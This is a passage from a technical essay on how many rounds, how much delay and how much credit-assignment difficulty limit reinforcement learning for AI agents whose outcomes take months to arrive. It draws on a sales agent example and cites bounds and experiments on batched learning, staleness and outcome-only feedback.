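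The million-to-ten ratio exaggerates the advance because SAC updates after every action. An earlier method that also learned a model of the environment used 100 to 300 deployments. The researchers also gave BREMEN the reward function, so it had to predict only how a robot's body moves and could then calculate the reward for any imagined movement. A sales agent would have no such function and would have to predict whether an imagined customer signs.

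### How few rounds could be enough

Theoretical results are very different for one-step and many-step problems. In a *bandit* problem, the agent picks one of several options, receives a reward and starts over. Choosing between two opening emails is a bandit problem if the company cares only about replies. Suppose one email gets replies from 10% of customers and the other from 12%. Sending each to about 3,800 customers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Enough copies could contact all of them at once, so one round of waiting for replies would be enough.

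The company may also care about the customers it loses during the test. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not using the best option from the start. With several rounds, the company can start with a small test and expand it as the result becomes clearer. A first round of $t_1$ customers costs at most about $t_1$ replies. After it, any difference too small to detect is at most about $1/\sqrt{t_1}$ per customer, so a second round that takes the total to $t_2$ costs about $t_2/\sqrt{t_1}$. If the company sizes the rounds so that each costs the same amount $R$, the totals grow as $R$, $R^{3/2}$, $R^{7/4}$ and so on. After $M$ rounds the total must equal all $T$ customers, which gives

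$$R \approx T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million customers, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives the following.

| Rounds | Approximate regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One customer at a time | 1,000 |

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet et al., 2016) worked out this theory for two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao et al., 2019) extended it to more. With $T$ customers, about $\log_2 \log_2 T$ rounds are enough to come within a constant factor of the regret from learning one customer at a time, which is 4.3 rounds for a million customers and 5.3 for a trillion. So in a bandit problem, parallel trials can replace nearly all of the waiting.

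Problems with many steps are harder because the agent may have to learn the early steps before it can reach the later ones. For example, a sale might have 24 stages with ten possible moves at each, only one of which keeps the customer interested. The right move at each stage is the same for every customer. If 1,000 copies choose moves at random, each has a one-in-ten chance of passing each stage, so about one copy will get through the first three. In the next round, every copy can repeat those three moves and explore the next three stages.

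| Copies per round | Stages learned per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 million | 6 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 2 |
| $10^{24}$ | 24 | 1 |

Each tenfold increase in copies gets the agent only one stage further per round.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that some such limit is unavoidable. They define *deployment complexity* as the number of deployments an algorithm needs to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Each deployment may collect at most $N$ episodes. The algorithm must fix $N$ in advance, and $N$ may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. This condition rules out solutions like the one in the last row of the table.

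Their results are for *linear Markov decision processes*, in which the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state are linear functions of $d$ features of the current state and action. The agent is given the features but not the functions, which can differ at each of the $H$ steps.

| Policies the agent may deploy | Deployments any algorithm needs in the worst case | Deployments their algorithm needs |
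|---|---|---|
| One deterministic policy at a time | at least of order $dH$ | of order $dH$ |
| Any policy, including random mixtures | at least of order $H/\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil$ | $H$ |

The lower bounds hold for $d \geq 4$. The algorithm in the second row also requires that some policy reach every direction in the feature space with at least a minimum strength, and it needs more episodes when that minimum is small. If the rules stay the same at every step, the lower bounds become $d$ for deterministic policies and the smaller of $d$ and $H$ for arbitrary ones, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

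Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment given in stages. If the first stage works badly, patients may refuse to continue, and the doctors then have too few cases to learn what works in the second. Treating more patients with the same poor first stage wouldn't help much.

Zhang and colleagues combined the bandit and many-step results in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They considered problems with a finite number of states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, where the learner has to schedule its policy changes in advance. Their algorithm achieves near-optimal regret with $O(H + \log_2\log_2 T)$ batches. They also proved that any algorithm whose regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a polynomial in the size of the problem, needs at least on the order of

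$$\frac{H}{\log_A T} + \log_2 \log_2 T$$

batches. In the 24-stage sale with a million episodes, the first term is $24/6 = 4$, and it grows with every added stage.

These are worst-case results, more useful for understanding how the number of rounds grows than for estimating how many episodes a real project needs. For example, with $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee for deterministic policies in Huang and colleagues requires more sales than any company could collect: around $10^{19}$ episodes per deployment over 201 deployments, or around $10^{11}$ per deployment over 601, even before constants and logarithmic factors.

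The worst case also assumes that the agent can't reach the late stages without learning the early ones. Huang's team note that the bounds can fall if the starting situations cover the whole range of states. In the 24-stage sale, if copies could start at any stage, they could try all ten moves at every stage in one round of 240 trials. A simulator makes this easy, because a developer can save the state at stage 20 and restart from there. A sales company can do something similar by assigning copies to customers already at different stages. But human salespeople or an earlier agent got those customers to that point, so what works on them may not work on customers the new agent brings in.

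A language model that has read a great deal about selling doesn't begin by choosing moves at random either. It can probably take some customers through every stage on the first day. The number of rounds it needs should therefore depend less on the forty emails in a sale than on how many stages it still can't reach reliably. Nobody has a good way to measure that number before deployment, so the bounds are hard to apply to a real product.

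### Why identical copies add less than their number

Huang and colleagues show that agents restricted to deterministic policies need up to $d$ times as many rounds. Under a deterministic policy, every copy does the same thing in the same situation, and in the worst case a whole deployment explores about one new direction. A well-chosen mixture of policies can explore every direction at once.

Randomness within a single policy helps only a little. Suppose the sales agent offers a free trial to one customer in a thousand. A thousand copies with one customer each would make one offer on average, and none 37% of the time. The other copies' results would mostly repeat what the company already knows. A coordinator could instead assign the free trial to 100 copies and learn something about it in the first round.

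*Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) identified three properties that a team of learning agents needs. The agents must adapt to new data as it arrives (adaptivity), stick with a plan long enough to see its delayed consequences (commitment), and divide the possibilities among themselves (diversity). A sales agent that chose a new strategy for each email would lack commitment and might never learn how any of them turns out.

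Their solution, *seed sampling*, gives each copy of the agent its own random seed, which it keeps. The seed determines how the copy fills gaps in the shared data, so one copy may act as if customers care most about price while another acts as if they care most about speed. As results come in, the copies' beliefs converge, but only where the evidence is strong.

When coordinated copies serve real customers, some customers get a strategy that the company thinks is probably worse, and the company has to check every strategy in the mixture before release. A company that always deploys its current best strategy avoids both problems but explores less in each round.

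Correlated outcomes reduce the value of extra copies too. The rule that averaging over $B$ episodes divides the variance by $B$ is strictly true only for independent samples, as McCandlish and colleagues point out. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ copies provide as much information about the average outcome as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand copies are worth 91, and even a million are worth fewer than 100. Sales made in the same month to the same industry could easily be this correlated, since one budget freeze would affect them all. Spreading the copies over different industries would help more than adding copies to the same one. (Copies that compete for the same customers can also change one another's results, which is a separate problem.)

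### Chains of dependent events

Even perfectly coordinated copies can't speed up a sale that requires a demonstration, then a trial, then approval from the customer's finance department.

Suppose the company wants to find the best of ten opening emails and the best of ten ways to support new customers, judging the support by whether customers renew after a year. It could test the emails first, waiting six months for signatures. It would then spend another six months signing customers with the best email and wait a year for renewals. This would take 24 months and need 20 groups of customers.

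The company could instead test all 100 combinations from the start. It would need five times as many groups, but it would finish in 18 months. A third choice with ten options would raise the number of combinations to 1,000. No number of copies could bring the time below 18 months, because a customer has to sign first and then renews a year later.

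## Updating a model while outcomes are still pending

During those 18 months, the company can start new sales every day, update the model on the outcomes that have arrived, and leave the rest pending.

Suppose every outcome takes 30 days to arrive and the company can release an update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's near on-policy loop. If it waited for each batch of outcomes before starting the next batch, it could complete 12 rounds a year. Starting a new batch every five hours would still bring no outcomes for the first 30 days, but after that a batch would arrive every five hours, allowing about 1,750 updates a year. The drawback is that the outcomes would be out of date, because 30 days contain 144 five-hour intervals and each outcome would come from a policy that is 144 updates old.

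Starting new trials before earlier ones finish doesn't speed up learning when each lesson depends on the result of the previous one. A lesson that reaches the model on 1 March changes the emails it sends that day, but the company doesn't find out whether the change worked until 31 March. The company can therefore build one lesson on another only 12 times a year.

### What delay costs in theory

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analyzed how delayed feedback affects regret, or lost reward, for a learner that makes one decision after another. Their bounds on regret depend mainly on how many outcomes are pending at once.

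In a *stochastic* problem, each option has fixed odds, and delay adds to regret. The learner keeps a queue of past outcomes for each option and runs an ordinary algorithm on the queues, as if there were no delay. When the algorithm picks an option whose queue is empty, the learner tries that option in the real world, and keeps trying it until an outcome arrives. These surplus tries are the cost of the delay. If option $i$ earns $\Delta_i$ less than the best one, and $G_i$ is the largest number of its outcomes pending at once, then

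$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{delayed}}] \le \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{prompt}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

The two opening emails have reply rates of 12% and 10%. If the company sends 1,000 emails a day and replies take five days, at most 5,000 are pending at once, so the company loses at most $0.02 \times 5{,}000 = 100$ replies to the delay. This loss occurs only once, whether the company goes on to contact a hundred thousand customers or ten million. But it grows with the number of copies of the model, because sending ten times as many emails a day leaves ten times as many pending.

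In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can change in any way from one decision to the next, and delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues' method gives each decision to a learner that isn't waiting for an outcome, and creates a new learner if all of them are. With $G$ outcomes pending, it needs $G+1$ learners, each of which sees only a fraction of the decisions. If one learner's regret over $n$ decisions grows as $\sqrt{n}$, the total is

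$$(G+1)\sqrt{\frac{n}{G+1}} = \sqrt{G+1}\,\sqrt{n}$$

With 143 outcomes pending, the bound on regret is 12 times as large as it would be with no delay. Joulani and colleagues could cite a proof that no method does better, but it covers only learners that also see what the other options would have earned.

A real market probably lies between these cases, since it changes but isn't adversarial. The stochastic result also assumes that good and bad outcomes are equally delayed. If customers refuse sooner than they sign, the queues fill with refusals first, and the company needs the correction for pending outcomes described earlier.

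Language models learn by taking small steps in their weights, and Stich and Karimireddy (2019), in *The Error-Feedback Framework*, analysed what delay does to such steps. In their delayed version of gradient descent, each step uses a gradient estimate $g$ from $\tau$ updates earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, g_{t-\tau}$$

Here $x$ stands for the weights and $\gamma$ for the step size. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient estimate. For a smooth function, the number of updates needed to bring the squared length of the gradient down to $\varepsilon$ is, apart from constants, of order

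$$\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The delay appears only in the first term. When $\tau$ is smaller than $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, the learner needs so many updates to average out the noise that the delay hardly matters.

That threshold is roughly the noise scale from the previous section divided by the batch size. If the noise scale is 100,000 episodes and each update uses 500, the noise outweighs the effect of a delay of up to about 200 updates. If the company runs ten times as many copies and uses 5,000 episodes per update, each update is more accurate, but the threshold falls to about 20 updates, so a lag of 144 would slow learning.

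Delay limits the step size too. A learner that overshoots keeps moving in the same direction for another $\tau$ updates before its data reflect the mistake, so the largest usable step is proportional to $1/\tau$.

Stich and Karimireddy assume the learner is minimising a fixed function. In reinforcement learning, the weights also determine which actions the agent takes, so an old gradient may be based on situations the current policy no longer encounters.

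### Reweighting old episodes

Suppose the old policy offered a discount to 10% of customers, and the current one would offer it to 30%. *Importance weighting* multiplies each old episode by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

An old sale with a discount counts three times, and one without a discount counts 0.78 times. With these weights, the old data has, on average, the mix of actions that the current policy would produce. The company has to record the old policy's probability of choosing each action when the agent acts, and weighting can't make up for missing data on actions that the old policy never took.

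The reweighted data are noisier because a few episodes carry much of the total weight. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, track this loss with the *effective sample size*, here as a share of the $N$ episodes:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the single discount decision, the share is 69%, so 1,000 old sales are as useful as about 690 fresh ones. But a sale contains many decisions, and their weights multiply. With ten independent decisions like this one, 1,000 old sales are only as useful as about 25 fresh ones. With forty, it would take more than two million old sales to match one fresh sale.

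Training programs for language models usually avoid this explosion by weighting each token separately. This corrects for the choice of token but not for whether the current policy would have reached that point in the conversation. Many programs also limit the weights. Piché and colleagues cap them at 5, which reduces the noise but gives too little weight to actions that have become much more likely under the current policy. The clip described in the previous section discards the updates for some tokens entirely.

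Clipping can discard important tokens. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 90 million training tokens from a run on old data and found that clipping mostly affected tokens where the model was unsure what to write next. Many were words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or connect steps of reasoning. Without the clip, the model learned much faster at first, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, and then collapsed.

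### Experiments with stale data

Most experiments on staleness train language models to solve mathematics problems. *AReaL* (2025) describes a system in which some processors generate answers while others train, with a cap on how many training steps old an answer may be. The paper reports that the ordinary clip works badly with old answers because it measures movement from the old policy and so pulls the model back towards it. The paper's *decoupled* clip still uses the old policy to calculate the weights but measures movement from a recent one. The table gives scores on a 2024 mathematics competition for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

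| Maximum staleness, in training steps | Ordinary clip | Decoupled clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The ordinary clip did worse at 4 steps than at 16, which suggests that individual runs vary a lot. In the main comparison, overlapping generation and training cut the time from 41 hours to 14.8 with no loss of accuracy.

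Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in rounds, generating several batches of answers with one policy and then making one update per batch. Training was stable with 32 updates per round and diverged with 64. Their own system loads new weights partway through an answer, so only the early part of the answer comes from much older weights. It learned about twice as fast as the 32-update version. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits on the number of updates with a similar system and chose eight.

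Zheng and colleagues tested much longer lags. They stored each batch of answers and trained on it once, at least 256 updates later. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, accuracy fell on all six models. Their replacement, M2PO, drops the tokens with the most extreme weights until the average squared logarithm of the remaining weights is below 0.04. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

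| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

These results are strong evidence that old answers still contain most of what the model needs to learn. But the table compares a new method on old data with an ordinary method on fresh data, so it doesn't show how much the delay alone hurts performance. Zheng and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, so any later decline wouldn't appear in the results.

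Training with a longer lag can go well at first and then decline. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of eight updates peaked at about 0.34 on the evaluation, compared with 0.30 for a run with a lag of one, but fell to 0.14 by step 449. A developer who had stopped early would have preferred the longer lag. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed completely at a lag of 32, while a corrected method at a lag of 16 scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% with fresh data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes the collapse largely to updates that penalise tokens the current model already rarely produces.

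Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the lag and the learning rate while training two small Llama models. Every 8, 16 or 32 updates, they refreshed the policy that generated the answers. Training was stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and it collapsed at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above. Doubling the interval therefore halved the largest stable learning rate, much as the theory of delayed gradients predicts. Among the unstable runs, a lower learning rate only postponed the collapse.

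If this pattern holds for longer lags, overlap helps much less. The model could safely change only by a certain amount during each 30-day wait, and dividing that change into 144 updates instead of 12 wouldn't raise the limit. Better algorithms may raise it. The limit also depends on the set-up, since in Zheng and colleagues' experiments ordinary GRPO lost accuracy at a lag of 256 but didn't collapse.

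### From updates to months

With daily updates, a six-month delay is a lag of about 180 updates, within the range Zheng and colleagues tested. With an update every five hours, the lag would be about 880 updates, far outside that range.

The number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. As Song and colleagues point out, the distance also depends on the learning rate and on whether successive updates point the same way. A company that replaces its underlying model could change the agent's behaviour more in one day than 256 small updates would. It can measure the shift directly by calculating the importance weights for its old episodes and the resulting effective sample size.

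The lag in these systems comes from inside the training process. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides it into updates that happen while the model is still writing an answer and updates that happen while the finished answer waits for training. The experiments also kept everything except the policy the same. The answer to a geometry problem doesn't change over 256 updates, but what a customer wants may change in six months. Importance weighting can correct for changes in how often the agent offers a discount, but not for changes in how customers respond to one. The results are therefore useful for judging how much policy mismatch training can tolerate, but they provide almost no evidence on whether six-month-old outcomes still describe the market.

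GRPO also relies on several attempts at the same problem, which real customers don't allow.

### When quick outcomes arrive first

Late results can also come from a different kind of work than early ones. In data from *DORA* (2026), another system that overlaps generation and training, fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared answers to equally difficult problems. The older answers were typically 47% longer, and long answers are more likely to finish after the next update. Similarly, a company's slow sales might be its difficult ones.

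A model that trains on whichever results arrive first can therefore learn to prefer actions that finish quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) reports this in an agent that writes programs to solve data-science problems. On a text-classification task, the programs' average running time fell drastically during training. The agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored 0.65. The loss was small in this case but could be larger in others.

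Yang and colleagues explain the bias with a count. If the policy chooses program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, and the program takes $\Delta t_x$ to run, then in a period $T$ the system collects about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

results from it. A one-minute program would produce ten times as many updates as an equally likely ten-minute one. Their correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, which cancels $\Delta t_x$, and divides by the batch's average running time to keep the updates from becoming too large. They report that the agent then stopped favouring fast solutions.

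The count is right if $\pi(x)$ is the share of working time that the system spends on $x$. But if each worker picks a program, waits for it to finish and picks again, then over a long period fast and slow programs finish in proportion to how often the policy picks them, so multiplying by the running time would give slow programs too much weight. Fast programs dominate only the early updates, or whenever slow ones run out of time. Before applying the correction, a developer should compare how many attempts of each kind started with how many produced a result.

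A sales agent that opens new deals without waiting for old ones has its main problem at the start, when only short deals have closed. Suppose that from January it opens equal numbers of small deals, which close in two weeks, and large ones, which take six months. Until July, every signed contract in the training data is for a small deal. Each of these contracts can push the model towards small deals, so by July it may have almost stopped opening large ones. Multiplying each result by the deal's duration can't prevent this because there are no results from large deals yet. The company could instead keep the share of large deals constant until the first ones close, and use the early results only to improve how the agent handles small deals.

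### Outcomes that outlive the model

When the large deals close in July, the company may have long since retired the model that opened them, and the market may have changed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, identify four kinds of change that an agent faces after release. The sales agent might cause a change itself if its frequent discounts teach customers to wait for the next one. Outside conditions might change if a rival raises its prices. The company might change its goal from signatures to renewals, and new customers might make requests unlike any in the earlier data.

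Behdin and colleagues conclude that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex for it to master. Their two commercial examples are Cursor's Tab and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Lyft's system learned from the results of its matches in real time and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both examples show that continual learning can keep up with a changing world when feedback is fast, but they provide much less support for it when outcomes take six months to arrive.

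Delay can matter because the better option may change before outcomes arrive. Suppose one sales pitch beats another by two percentage points, and this advantage drifts randomly, with a standard deviation of one point after a month. If the drift follows a normal distribution, the chance that the better pitch has become the worse one is about 2% after one month. After six months, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ points, and the chance is about 21%. The risk remains even if the company measured the original advantage perfectly, so running more copies wouldn't reduce it.

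Outcomes from a retired model can still be useful. If the model wrote sales emails, for example, the sales it started may show that hospitals take longer than schools to approve a purchase, which probably depends little on who wrote the emails. The company could use those outcomes to predict how customers behave, while giving them little or no weight when it updates how the current model writes emails.

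## Finding which steps earned the outcome

When a six-month sale closes, the company still has to work out which of the agent's actions deserve the credit. We can assume for now that the agent's work decided the result, rather than a budget freeze or a rival's prices.

The simplest training methods don't try to tell the steps apart. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$ an *advantage* of

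$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its final reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts out of eight succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets +1 and every action in a failed one gets −1. As Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, point out, this reinforces useless actions in successful attempts and suppresses useful ones in failed attempts. An excellent demonstration followed by a botched quote counts as a bad demonstration.

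### Noise and bias

These mistakes tend to cancel out over many episodes, because good demonstrations turn up more often in successful sales. But longer episodes need more averaging. The gradient estimate from one episode of $T$ actions is

$$g = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

An action that had no effect on the outcome still adds a term to this sum. The term averages to zero over many episodes, but in any single episode it pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction. Suppose one email decides the sale. As $T$ grows, the useful part of the gradient stays the same size while the variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$, so the company needs about $T$ times as many sales for the same accuracy. If all the emails matter equally, each has only $1/T$ of the effect, and the number of sales needed grows as $T^2$. With forty emails, the company needs about 40 times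 as many sales as with one email in the first case, and about 1,600 times as many in the second.

In Wei and colleagues' measurements on simulated control tasks, the noise scale grew roughly in proportion to episode length, which is close to the lower figure.

A critic, the second model that predicts the final reward from partway through an episode, can reduce this noise. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction before action $t$ and only the final outcome counts, the action's credit is the change in the prediction:

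$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic estimates a 30% chance of a signature before the demonstration and 55% after it. The demonstration gets a credit of +0.25, whatever happens later. If the botched quote then lowers the estimate to 10%, the quote gets −0.45. The credits for all the steps add up to the final result minus the critic's first prediction.

The drawback of relying on a critic's predictions is that they can be biased. If the critic predicts that 80% of customers who ask for a quote will sign, when the true figure is 50%, the agent gets too much credit for persuading people to ask for quotes. Running more copies of the agent doesn't remove this error unless the critic learns from the results, and the signatures still take just as long to arrive.

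Critics have a mixed record with language agents. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO, which uses a critic, completed 54.4% of the tasks, while GRPO, which does not, completed 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly better than GRPO, completing 80.4% compared with 77.6%.

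### How much information one result carries

The philosopher Toby Ord calculated how little a final result can teach a model in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when $p$ is one half. It falls to 0.47 bits when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and to 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%.

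Ord compared this with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict each token of existing text. Each token provides up to 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce a whole episode to get one bit. Ord estimated that early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million output tokens, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord also cited the software engineer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit per month.

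Ord's figure is about computation and Newman's is about time, and running copies in parallel helps only with time. A thousand copies working on separate month-long projects could return up to 1,000 bits a month, or fewer if their outcomes are correlated. But each bit would still take a million tokens or more.

A developer can get more than one bit of information from an episode by scoring partial success. Eight equally likely grades would carry three bits. A 32-bit score could carry up to 32, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

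The text of the episode contains far more information than the score. At 3 bits per token, a 200-token reply from a customer carries about 600 bits, and the model can learn to predict such replies without waiting for the sale to close. That would teach it how customers respond, but not which responses lead to a signature. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a similar calculation, one reader replied that AlphaGo got hundreds of bits per game by learning to imitate the full set of move probabilities from its own search. This describes the later versions of AlphaGo, whose search relied on a perfect simulator of Go. A sales agent has no such simulator of customers.

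Bits also don't measure usefulness. Ord noted that whether a task succeeded almost always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters very little. Picking out the one decisive email from forty takes only $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, so six perfectly informative results would be enough in principle. Real results are much less informative, because customers vary and nobody has designed the sales as experiments. Ord's calculation is therefore a sound upper limit on what an agent can learn from a pass-or-fail score, but a poor guide to how fast a particular agent will improve.

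### An experiment on length alone

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. To isolate the effect of length, Kim, Cho and colleagues (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026) built tasks that used the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. They used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In Sudoku, they varied the length by changing the number of empty cells.

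Task length alone was enough to destabilise training. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's automated summary of the study, reports that performance collapsed at the third and fourth levels of difficulty, which had 20 to 30 empty cells, but not at the two shorter levels.

Two changes to the tasks made training more stable. The first allowed *macro actions*, which bundle several steps into one decision. Filling three cells at a time, for example, turns 30 decisions into 10. According to WisPaper, letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number. The second rewarded subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, so that a mistake in the last block no longer counted against correct work in the first. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* describes a similar method that divides each episode at milestones and credits partial progress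 within each segment.

Models trained on these shortened tasks could also solve longer ones. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells solved some with 45. Better accuracy at each step could explain this. At 98% accuracy per cell, a model would fill 45 cells without a mistake 40% of the time, but at 99.5% it would succeed 80% of the time. The models did not generalise as well to puzzles that required a new solving technique.

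labindex, a research index, lists a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the main one in the study, so the point at which training collapses may be different for larger models. Subgoals are also unusually easy to check in Sudoku. A sales agent could earn credit for every demonstration it books, but many of those customers might never intend to buy.

*h1* (2025) explains the collapse mathematically with a simplified model in which an answer is right only if every step is right. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 40-step task about once in 7,500 attempts, so nearly every attempt scores zero. *h1* proves that training directly on full-length tasks requires a batch that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this, and in the model it works as well as rewarding every step. Developers can easily shorten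 a programming exercise, but they can't do the same with a real sale, because the customer decides when to sign.

### Proved limits of outcome-only feedback

The difficulty doesn't have to be exponential. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that explore for themselves and see only the total reward at the end of each episode. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly

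$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ measures how complicated a set of functions the learner has to choose from. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the *coverability*, measures how hard it is for one collection of data to cover all the situations that different policies would reach. Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the bound by 64. The guarantee also requires that the learner's functions can represent the true rewards and the long-term value of each action, along with the intermediate estimates that the algorithm calculates.

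The same paper proves that some problems with only two steps are exponentially hard when the agent sees only the total reward. In its example, the agent already knows how its actions change the situation, and the reward depends on $d$ features through a fairly simple formula. An agent that sees a reward after each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, whereas one that sees only the total needs exponentially many in $d$. The total doesn't show what each step contributed. For instance, an email that gains 0.3 and a follow-up that loses 0.3 have the same total as two emails that do nothing.

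Chen and colleagues show that an obvious shortcut, estimating each step's reward from past totals and then exploring using those estimates, can fail completely because bad estimates can keep sending the agent to places where it learns nothing. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the step rewards and long-term values together.

Learning from outcomes is easier when the learner's data already covers the relevant situations. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about coverage, it is no harder than learning from step-by-step scores, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The paper suggests that any advantage of step-level scores in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found such an advantage: a model trained on step-level labels was better at choosing among 500 solutions to a mathematics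 problem than models trained on outcomes. A company with a large and varied archive of past sales may therefore have less need for step-level scores than one just starting to sell.

Combining many decisions into one score is a different problem from delay. Joulani and colleagues' results on delayed feedback assume that each decision's own outcome eventually arrives. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, studied coding tasks of 10 to more than 200 turns, each with a single score at the end. At every turn, a learner chooses one of $K$ ways to adjust the agent's internal activations. If it makes the same choice throughout each task, then over $B$ tasks of $L$ turns its regret is at most of order

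$$L\sqrt{KB}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. For the same total number of turns, this bound is ten times as large with 100-turn tasks as with one-turn tasks.

Luan and colleagues then gave the learner a prediction of the reward at each turn. If every prediction is within $\delta$ of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, the main term in the bound falls to $\delta L\sqrt{KB}$. Predictions accurate to within 0.1 would make that term ten times smaller. The analysis assumes that a task's score is the sum of separate contributions from each turn, which is doubtful when one bad edit can ruin all the work before it.

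### Scoring steps in hindsight

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to judge which actions mattered, once the result is known. It works as follows.

1. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a final reward $R$.
2. The training program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability that the model now gives to each action $a_t$ in the attempt. It averages the log-probability over the action's tokens, which keeps long actions from scoring lower just because of their length. Call the result $h_t$.
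3. It divides $h_t$ by the average for all the actions in the same attempt, and limits the ratio to a set range. This gives a weight $\rho_t$.
4. It multiplies the weight by the final reward, with a discount $\gamma$ for each remaining step, to get $Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$.
5. It standardises these values across the group of attempts and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets any negative adjustment to zero.

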